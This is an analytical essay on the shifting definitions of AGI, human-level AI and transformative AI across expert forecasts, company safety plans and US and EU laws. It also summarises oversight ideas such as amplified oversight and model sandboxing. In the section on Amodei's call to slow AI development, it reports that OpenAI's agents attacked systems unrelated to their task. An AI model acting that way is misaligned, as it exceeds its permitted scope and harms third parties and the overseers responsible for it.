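The forecast date for HLMI moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier in that same short period. The 2023 respondents gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and the same chance of full automation by 2037.

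These answers are now out of date. The respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey.

### Sixty-nine years between two questions

Taken literally, the two definitions give no reason to expect full automation to come later. An occupation consists of tasks, including deciding what to do next and combining the separate pieces of work. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can therefore also do every occupation.

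Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying the questions describe different stages, since full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey told both groups to disregard adoption, so deployment should not have distinguished the questions. Some respondents may have pictured robots in every workplace anyway, in which case part of the gap comes from their ignoring that instruction.

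Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they point out two differences in how they asked the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so anyone who feared a major war had a reason to give a later date for full automation. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents also had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

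The second difference could matter a lot. Suppose a respondent thinks of five very hard jobs and gives each an independent 87 per cent chance of being automatable by 2047. The chance that all five will be automatable by then is 0.87⁵, or about 50 per cent. For twenty such jobs, the chance falls to 0.87²⁰, or about 6 per cent. Respondents who consider "every task" in the abstract may not think of any hard cases.

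One wording effect is easier to isolate because the forecast target stays the same. Half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, while the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. The date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. RAND's report puts framing effects within one definition at ten to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year gap here.

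Two answers about the same event can therefore differ by at least 17 years. The 69-year gap probably comes partly from such effects and partly from people imagining different events, and the survey cannot separate the two. The gap also changed by 35 years between 2022 and 2023 while the definitions stayed much the same, which is hard to explain if it measures a fixed distance between two milestones.

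Answers to another survey question slightly support the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come while they worked in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But the question was about single areas of AI, and general ability could take longer.

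### HLMI in RAND's own report

The summary of RAND's report describes HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. The chapter on definitions requires only that AI "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", wording that the chapter on methods attributes to the 2023 survey.

| | RAND's summary | RAND's later chapters | The 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Every task | Most professions | Every task |
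| Quality | Better than people | As good as a typical person | Better than human workers |
| Cost | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Cheaper than human workers |

The summary is nearly right, omitting only the cost requirement. The later wording describes a far easier target. A system that matched the typical worker in 60 out of 100 professions, at twice the cost, would meet the later wording but fail every part of the survey's definition. A reader who applied the 2047 date to the easier target would therefore think AI researchers expected much slower progress than they did.

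The easier wording comes from an older survey, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). Its respondents, who answered in 2012 and 2013, gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI. The mean was 2081, 41 years later, because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 but none in the past, which pulled the mean upward.

In its appendix, RAND lists this survey first in a series of forecasts for HLMI (around mid-century, then 2061, then 2047) and calls the series a consistent shift towards earlier dates. But the dates move later before they move earlier, and the first forecast is for a different target. Comparing the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys is much safer. RAND also describes Ajeya Cotra's 2020 median forecast of about 2050 as the date for AGI in one chapter and for transformative AI in the appendix.

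Sarma and colleagues used language models to draft their report, and they list inconsistent terminology among the recurring faults they had to correct. A few cases seem to remain. These do not undermine the report's main finding that forecasts have moved earlier, because forecasts also moved earlier in surveys and on forecasting sites that kept their questions the same. But they show how easily a date can become separated from its definition, even in a report that warns against this.

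### Forecasts in 2026

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, deals with the vagueness of AGI by publishing rules for settling each question. Its question on "general AI" requires a "single unified software system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists a two-hour Turing test among the requirements. In this test, people and machines can send text, images and audio, and the judges try hard to tell them apart. A collection of separate agents that did most of the world's work would not count unless somebody could present it as one system.

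The site also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which likewise rules out a collection of specialised subsystems. Either a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that a system meets the criteria can settle it, according to Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. This resembles OpenAI's panel for verifying AGI, except that everyone can read the criteria in advance. Greg Brockman's remark in September that "I do think we're there" would not have settled the question, because he did not say the model met these criteria.

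In 2020, Metaculus users expected general AI in about 2070. By late October 2025, their median forecast was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045, according to the page for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question by the Metaculus user Anthony. By mid-March 2026, the median had moved to September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. Sarma and colleagues think forecasting sites give earlier dates than surveys partly because a target with concrete rules is narrower, and so easier to reach, than most people's idea of AGI. The Metaculus shift of more than 35 years is better evidence of changing opinion than any comparison with a survey, because the forecasters were all answering the same question.

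The expert survey with the most exact definition gives a much later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey conducted in April and May 2026. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term predictions. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of its useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047.

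News stories can easily leave out the condition attached to the experts' forecast. The median expert gives that condition an 80 per cent chance of being met and, if it is met, gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). For the overall chance to reach 50 per cent, the conditional chance must reach 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The conditional forecast is 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so it passes 62.5 per cent in about 2057.

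This date is surprisingly late, because the panel's AGI should be easier to achieve than the HLMI of the 2023 survey. It does not have to do physical work, may cost more than people and may fail at a tenth of the tasks. Yet the panel's date for even odds is about ten years later than that survey's 2047. Part of the difference may be that the panel's AGI must be on sale and the panel must agree on it, and the two groups of experts were not the same. The panel has also underestimated progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

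Other forecasters expect human-level AI much sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 among people who had predicted AI's progress in 2025. It also uses the term HLMI, but defines it as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which excludes surgery, plumbing and other physical work.

Shane Legg of Google DeepMind makes separate forecasts for "minimal AGI" and "full AGI". He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, while full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. In an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. In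 November 2026 he provisionally raised the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to 65 per cent, according to Digg.

Demis Hassabis, who founded the company with Legg, uses "AGI" for something like Legg's full AGI. One test he has proposed is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that he expected AGI within two to three years, so by late 2029. That is several years earlier than Legg's interview estimate for full AGI, which was between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028, though Legg may have changed his estimate since. Someone who ignored the definitions might compare Hassabis's forecast with Legg's forecast for minimal AGI and wrongly conclude that Hassabis was slightly more cautious.

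### Advice in a simulated crisis

RAND has also observed people with different definitions advising a president in a simulated crisis. Its "Day After AGI" exercises last about two hours and bring together policymakers, researchers and people from industry. By late 2025 the team had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios, according to Girven, who writes for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of one scenario. US intelligence reports that China's Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support. The players discuss the options and recommend a response.

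The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they understood AGI to be. Players who thought that AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. A month's delay could be disastrous if reaching the company's threshold means that a decisive weapon exists, but if it means that a model has passed a hard test, officials can check the test before they act.

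RAND's forecasting report slightly overstates the evidence when it describes this as a direct demonstration that advice varies dramatically with the definition. Predd and colleagues observed discussions and did not assign definitions to players at random, so a player who already favoured a tough policy towards China may have preferred a dramatic definition. Players' advice also depended on their values, so a shared definition would not have settled their disagreement. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those who worried most about threats to humanity were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

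### Disagreement under one definition

People who share a definition of AGI can still disagree widely about when it will arrive. In Sarma and colleagues' account of the main positions, people who think that larger versions of current systems will be enough expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The most sceptical of those who think it needs new ideas expect it in the 2050s or later. Both groups are forecasting the first stage, human-level ability, so terminology explains little of the gap between them. Sarma and colleagues give no figure for that gap, but these dates suggest a rough one of at least 20 years.

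Some other disputes become smaller once people say which stage they mean. How fast AI will spread through the economy doesn't affect when a capable system first exists. But even an argument that seems purely empirical can depend on a definition. "Takeoff" is the period of rapid improvement that might follow human-level AI. Bostrom measures it by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If a laboratory went from human-level AI to superintelligence in a month and kept it secret for years, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's measure and might still be slow by Christiano's.

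Narrow questions show most clearly that forecasters disagree for reasons other than how they define AGI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81 per cent and another quarter gave 30 per cent. AI solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in 2026, so the more confident experts were closer to the truth.

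Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted AI's progress in 2025 about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can therefore agree on what HLMI is and predict the next year of progress with similar accuracy, yet still disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

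## The words companies choose in their safety plans

A loose definition of AGI makes a forecast of its arrival date misleading, and in a safety plan it can lead a company to prepare for the wrong danger or act at the wrong time. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published plans for keeping advanced AI safe, but they use different terms for the AI their plans cover.

We can test how much a word matters by replacing it with another and checking whether the recommendation still makes sense. If an adviser urges governments to pay for safety research before AGI arrives, changing "AGI" to "transformative AI" makes little difference, since both terms refer to roughly the same years. But if a company promised to cut a model off from the internet once it qualified as transformative AI, rather than as AGI, the company could leave the model online until its effects showed up in economic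 statistics, which might be years too late.

### Google DeepMind's target level

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AI from seriously harming humanity. The plan is aimed at Exceptional AGI, the fourth level on the scale by Morris and colleagues. A system reaches this level by doing at least as well as "the 99th percentile of skilled adults" at many kinds of non-physical work. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this level for illustration and that no single level marks the point where the dangers begin, but their choice still shapes the plan.

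The level of capability a plan assumes matters most for supervision. An expert can usually check the work of a system that performs like an average professional. At the 99th percentile, few people may be able to judge the system's answers, just as a human overseer would struggle to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Shah and colleagues therefore rely on "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people supervise AI. For example, two copies of a model might look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a human judge.

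The target also sets an upper limit on the capabilities the plan covers. Shah and colleagues leave for later the new risks that superintelligence might bring and the possibility that a system's goals drift. They can do this because they assume general ability will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. There may still be little time, because they also find it plausible that automated research will accelerate itself. If the step from Exceptional AGI to superintelligence would take two years at today's pace, and automation made research twelve times as fast, Google DeepMind would have two months to solve the problems it had put off. Shah and colleagues respond that AI may have to take on more of the safety work too.

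Safeguards against misuse hardly depend on whether a model counts as AGI. Google DeepMind tests models for specific dangerous abilities and adds protections when a score passes a threshold. A model could pass the threshold for cyberattacks even if it was poor at other work, such as accounting.

Replacing Exceptional AGI with comprehensive AI services would disturb the plan much more. Its first author, Rohin Shah, certainly knew the alternative, since he had summarised Drexler's report in 2019. The plan distinguishes four sources of harm:

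- misuse, in which a person tells the AI to do harm
- misalignment, in which the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent
- mistakes, in which the AI does not know that it is causing harm
- structural risks, which come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault

Shah and colleagues cover only the first two kinds of risk. If general capability belonged to a collection of services, more of the danger would be structural. In the sepsis experiment, for example, each agent did its part of the job, but the team still built a program that missed patients. Some of the plan's safeguards would still apply. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to do more specialised work than human employees, so developers can restrict each system's access more tightly, and this approach would be well suited to Drexler's services. But the plan would not address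 much of what could go wrong. Researchers at the same company addressed this problem eight months later in their proposals for patchwork AGI.

If the plan targeted "transformative AI", it would also have to cover obedient surveillance software that keeps a government in power permanently. If the government had developed the software itself, this would be neither misuse nor misalignment as Shah and colleagues define them, because nothing would go against the developer's intent.

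### Anthropic and "powerful AI"

Anthropic at first used Open Philanthropy's term, "transformative AI". Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes preparing for "a world where rapid AI progress leads to transformative AI systems" and urges companies, policymakers and civil society to put serious effort into planning for such systems.

That recommendation would still hold if the term were changed to "AGI". Anthropic thought AI might equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade, so it had much the same systems in mind. It also organised its research around how difficult safety turns out to be, whatever the AI is called. If existing methods were nearly sufficient, Anthropic would speed up beneficial uses and help with misuse and economic disruption. If nobody could control very advanced AI, its job would be to collect the evidence and warn others.

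Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later chose a term of his own. What Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), calls "powerful AI" is a model, or possibly several interacting models, with these properties:

- It is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, mathematics and writing.
- It can use everything available to a person who works at a computer, such as text, video, a mouse and the internet.
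- It works on its own for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

Amodei summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a footnote, he calls AGI an imprecise term that has gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype". He would also have accepted "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as a name.

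Most definitions of AGI describe what one system can do and leave out the number of copies. A million copies working at ten times human speed could do about as much thinking as ten million people, or a hundred million people at a hundred times human speed. The number and speed of copies matter for the threat model, an account of what could go wrong and how. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeats the definition and calls this the level of AI that "raises civilizational concerns". He asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million people more capable than any Nobel Prize winner appeared somewhere in the world around 2027, thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. They might be hostile, or obey a terrorist or a dictator. Even if they were peaceful, they might cause mass unemployment.

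The argument would fail if it used "AGI" in its common sense. A single, expensive system that matched an ordinary office worker would meet many definitions of AGI, but it would not worry a national security adviser. Using "superintelligence" would weaken the argument less. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats "powerful AI" as Amodei's term for superintelligence, writing of Anthropic "racing to superintelligence (here 'powerful AI')". This is a fair reading of a million cooperating geniuses, though a single copy might not *greatly* exceed people in virtually every domain, which Bostrom's definition requires.

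By September 2026 Amodei's central recommendation did not depend on any such level: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that had nothing to do with their task. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a slowdown, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two would be very useful.

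Neither AGI nor the transformation of society works as a substitute here. If companies had to slow their approach to AGI, they would need to know where it begins, and Greg Brockman could reply that OpenAI had already passed that point. A rule to slow the transformation of society would let companies train models as fast as they liked, provided they released them gradually. It would delay new medicines without slowing the feedback that worries Amodei, which takes place inside the companies before release.

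Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that legislation include speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that develops its successors. Enforcing such limits would require a way to measure the pace, and the word "full" could greatly affect when they apply. In the earlier example of a 100-day research project, automating 90 days of the work made research about five times as fast while people still did the rest. A limit that took effect only at complete automation would come after most of that acceleration.

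### OpenAI's changing vocabulary

OpenAI uses more terms than the others. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. He warns that a few companies might control "superintelligence", and says OpenAI's goal is "to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as ...". He does not define any of these terms.

The mission would still make sense if "transformative AI" replaced "AGI", because anyone who wants AGI to benefit humanity presumably wants the same for other equally important AI. But the goal of wide distribution would no longer make sense, because AI that excelled only at designing viruses might be transformative, and Altman certainly does not want to give that to everyone. He warns elsewhere in the text that very capable models could make it easier to create a new pathogen.

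The meaning of "superintelligence" is also unclear. Altman moves from the danger that a few companies will control superintelligence to the goal of giving people truly general AI, as though the two were the same thing. Seven months later, he and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). If the two terms mean the same thing, OpenAI aims to distribute something it might decide never to build. The two positions are consistent if superintelligence is a higher level than general AI, but then Altman's April argument switched from one to the other partway through.

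The November proposal also shows that a safety plan may depend little on the meaning of a prominent word. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and suggests perplexity as one of the common benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the next three words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and its perplexity is the inverse, 4. A better model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Developers can calculate perplexity without agreeing on what superintelligence is. But it doesn't measure whether people can monitor a model, so that would require other evaluations.

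OpenAI describes its working safeguards in narrower terms. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers frontier models at three stages. During research, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes (closed computing environments). When employees begin to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, OpenAI adds protection against misuse by the public.

Neither "AGI" nor "transformative AI" would work as a substitute here. If only AGI had to stay in a sandbox, researchers would first have to agree on whether GPT-6 Astra qualified, which is disputed. They might not know that a rule covering only transformative AI applied until the model had left the sandbox and changed the world.

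Some of OpenAI's rules depend on a single ability rather than on how general a model is. In August, OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra because Astra models may have "a critical level of cyber capability", though it was not yet sure that they did. Some training and evaluation stayed paused until that work could move to more secure systems.

### Direction, trigger, scope and threat model

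The following table applies several of these terms to four imaginary systems, with "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's sense.

| System | Exceptional AGI | Powerful AI | Transformative AI | Critical cyber capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the median professional at every office job | No | No | Probably, if it is cheap enough | Probably not |
| Finds software flaws better than any person and does little else | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
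| A network of agents that together outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Only if the network counts as one system | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Obedient surveillance software that makes a dictatorship permanent | No | No | Yes | No |

These differences matter little to someone who only wants to ask people to prepare for the coming decades. Altman's mission and Anthropic's 2023 appeal both use their terms this way, so readers can treat "AGI" and "transformative AI" as interchangeable there.

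The differences matter when a term sets a *trigger*, the condition for taking some action. A company that waited for AGI or powerful AI before acting would do nothing about the second system, even though a criminal could use it immediately. The differences also matter for *scope*. A law or plan that covers single systems may not apply to the network in the third row. A threat model based on AI that disobeys would miss the surveillance software, because that software follows its instructions.

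A more demanding term can make a safety plan more or less cautious, depending on how the plan uses it. Exceptional AGI is harder to reach than AGI as commonly defined. Shah and colleagues use it to decide which problems to solve in advance, so the higher level makes them prepare for more problems. If a company used the same level to trigger a safeguard, it would wait longer before putting the safeguard in place.

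### Why they chose these words

Amodei's stated reasons for avoiding "AGI" mostly concern how his audience will react. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he writes that a "sci-fi" tone leads people to take claims about AI less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. He later blames language that sounded like religion or science fiction for a political backlash against worries about AI risk. Mowshowitz objects that such labels make it easy to dismiss people who are more worried than Amodei. Avoiding the term may win over sceptics, but it also distances Amodei from the people who first warned about AI risk.

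The other companies' reasons mostly have to be inferred, but habit probably plays a part. Shane Legg, who helped to popularise "AGI", co-wrote both the Levels of AGI paper and Google DeepMind's safety plan, so the company already had its own scale to use. Amodei was one of the three AI researchers whose advice Karnofsky relied on in 2016, when Open Philanthropy adopted "transformative AI", and Anthropic used the same term seven years later. These links are suggestive, but neither company has given them as the reason for its choice.

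A document's purpose explains its wording better than a company's preference for one word, because the same company changes its terms from one document to the next. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with regulation, and it takes its scope from legal terms used in California and the European Union, which regulators will recognise. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* places its proposed requirements on "frontier developers", even though Amodei's essays are about powerful AI, a term chosen for readers to picture.

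Companies may choose their words for commercial advantage, but this is hard to demonstrate. Fortune (2026) describes *The Adolescence of Technology* as partly a marketing message, since much of the work that makes Anthropic's models safer also makes them more reliable for business customers. It adds that this does not make Amodei insincere. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* argues that Altman's principles also serve to justify OpenAI's business decisions. Altman partly confirms this by presenting OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power as a consequence of its belief in universal prosperity.

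Altman published *Our principles* on 26 April, the day before OpenAI and Microsoft announced the agreement that apparently ended their AGI clause. By then OpenAI would have had little to lose by leaving the term undefined, but there is no evidence that this was why it did so. OpenAI did state a commercial motive for the November limits. Anews reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its pause in September as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind their rivals.

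The companies also choose words for what they plan to do. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), they have settled on "the more anodyne term 'pacing'". The term is milder than "pausing", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei took it up. But pacing is also a different policy from pausing. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and wants companies to keep training models while they take enough time to make them safe. What pacing requires is less clear, and Mowshowitz (2026) opens *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* with that question.

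### The case against AGI as a goal

Some critics object to aiming for AGI at all. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that talk of AGI worsens six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals. A goal should serve scientific, engineering and social needs, and people can fairly ask who sets it and what makes it legitimate. The term "AGI" makes these questions easy to skip because it sounds like a goal everyone has already accepted. The paper recommends pursuing several specific goals instead or, if the field insists on a single one, supporting and benefiting human beings.

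The companies' safeguards partly support this argument. Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds and OpenAI's cyber rule are clearer because they refer to specific abilities. Similarly, a hospital that wanted fewer missed diagnoses could state that goal and measure whether it met it. The proposed replacement, "benefiting human beings", is less convincing because it is at least as vague as AGI and people disagree about it even more. The paper's stronger proposal is to have many goals, each of which can succeed or fail separately.

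*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which promises results soon and ends in disappointment if they fail to appear, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date. Nobody can check such a promise in the present, so investment and attention continue. Vagueness also makes a technology's reputation more durable, because supporters of a broad technology can change its name or purpose after a setback, whereas a promise about a specific medicine can fail visibly. The paper argues that venture capital investors profit from this uncertainty, and that visions of a distant future help to present regulation as obsolete and private companies as the proper guardians of humanity.

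This explains well why an undefined goal can be useful to a company that is raising money, but it is weaker as an account of AI itself. Belsunces Gonçalves says that AGI has not been shown to be feasible, yet AI has since solved famous mathematical problems, and in September 2026 people were arguing about whether AGI had already arrived. The paper is also a theoretical reading of public statements, so it cannot show how much less investors would have paid for a more precise promise. Not all the companies present regulation as obsolete, either. Amodei is asking for legislation, though a critic might answer that he also wants a large say in what it contains.

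A detailed definition also makes hype easier to catch. In 2024, Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026, he thought it could be as little as one to two years away. Readers can see that the earliest date has moved and can compare the best current models with his list, but they can't make these checks for Altman's "truly general AI".

The usual defence of "AGI", which Matthijs Maas has made, is that the public needs the word to hold companies to their stated aim. OpenAI's case partly supports this. Because the company has kept the same mission since 2018, journalists could compare Altman's principles with the charter. Euronews (2026) noted the new emphasis on giving everyone access to AI, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change as "Less AGI, more power question". Altman also does not repeat the charter's promise to stop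 competing with a careful rival that gets close to AGI first. He expects only "periods" in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects.

A familiar word helps people notice such changes, but not judge whether a company has kept its promise. OpenAI's mission has no date, and people could argue indefinitely over whether AGI has benefited *all* of humanity. Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee is much easier to check, because the evaluators can say publicly if Anthropic shuts them out. He reported in November that the company had begun working with them.

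## Laws that regulate advanced AI under other names

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States regulate "general-purpose AI models" and "frontier models", and do not use the terms AGI, comprehensive AI services (CAIS) or transformative AI (TAI). Vague wording in a statute can leave courts unable to apply the law, or lead them to apply it to the wrong people, whereas in a company's safety plan it may damage little more than the company's credibility.

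### The European and Californian definitions

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, trace the first of these terms to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale", meaning it learned by predicting parts of its training data, such as the next word. It must also display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Developers must be able to build it into a variety of other systems, and the definition applies regardless of how the model is placed on the market.

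The definition doesn't compare the model with people, so models that fall well short of AGI can qualify. The Act has a second tier, with heavier duties, for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, Article 51 puts a model in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also place models below that threshold in the tier.

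California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, starts from a similar idea. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. If 10,000 chips each did 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would take about 116 days of continuous work to reach the threshold.

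| | EU general-purpose AI model | EU model with systemic risk | California frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Generality | Capabilities at the level of the most advanced models | Generality and computation |
| Computation | No figure in the definition | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Can officials add a model below the figure? | Not applicable | Yes | No |

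SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier-AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American think tank AEI.

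Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that three-quarters of the binding instruments relevant to general-purpose AI do not define it. Most definitions appear in guidance and strategy documents, where a mistake has few consequences.

### AGI and superintelligence in US law

Congress has put AGI into at least one law, though that law doesn't require companies to watch for it. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a US Senate bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Department of Defense by 1 April 2026. The defence act that became law that December kept the deadline but called the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) still used "artificial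 general intelligence" in its headline.

The committee must develop policy on advanced systems, "including those approaching artificial general intelligence", according to a summary in ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Nobody outside government gains or loses a right when a system comes close to AGI, so loose wording does as little harm here as it did in OpenAI's charter.

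The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" by three characteristics. It can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and it might be able to modify itself in ways that get around human control. The second characteristic is close to the usual definition of AGI and well short of Bostrom's superintelligence. The president's order of September 2026 applies "Super Intelligence" to all AI, so the term now has at least three meanings in American lawmaking and research.

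### What a legal definition has to do

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, by Matthijs Maas, lists the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's six requirements for a legal definition of AI. The definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others add that a developer should be able to tell whether the law covers a model before releasing it, and ideally before building it. SB 53 has similar criteria. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year and consider whether developers can apply them before training, how simple they are and whether outsiders can check the result.

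The requirements of precision and flexibility can conflict. A fixed number is not flexible, and a flexible phrase such as "the most advanced models" is hard to apply on any given day.

| Requirement | AGI | CAIS | TAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers enough | No, it misses narrow but dangerous systems | No, it misses a single dangerous agent | No, it misses disasters too small to transform society |
| Does not cover too much | Depends on the definition | No, it includes harmless services such as translation | No, it includes AI whose effects are all good |
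| Precise | No | No, nobody can say when the services are "comprehensive" | Only in parts of Karnofsky's longer definition |
| Understandable | Roughly | Hardly known outside AI safety | Easy to misread |
| Practicable | Not without an agreed test | No, somebody would have to test all the services together | Not until economists have measured the effects |
| Flexible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear before release | Only with an agreed test | No, clients may combine services afterwards | Not under the rough definition |

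All three do well on flexibility because none depends on a particular method of building AI. Maas counts this as an advantage of terms such as AGI, since a law that used them would not need rewriting whenever engineers changed their techniques.

CAIS poses a further problem because a law has to assign its duties to somebody. If one company sells a planning service, another sells a coding service and a client connects them, no single company has developed the general capability. Lawmakers could regulate each service or the market in which they trade, as the DeepMind researchers proposed for patchwork AGI, but the legal definition would then describe those services or that market.

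Courts might also interpret "transformative AI" in a statute differently from experts because, as Maas points out, judges in many countries give a word its widely shared, ordinary meaning. A judge unfamiliar with Karnofsky's definition could reasonably decide that software that transformed a bank's customer service was transformative AI.

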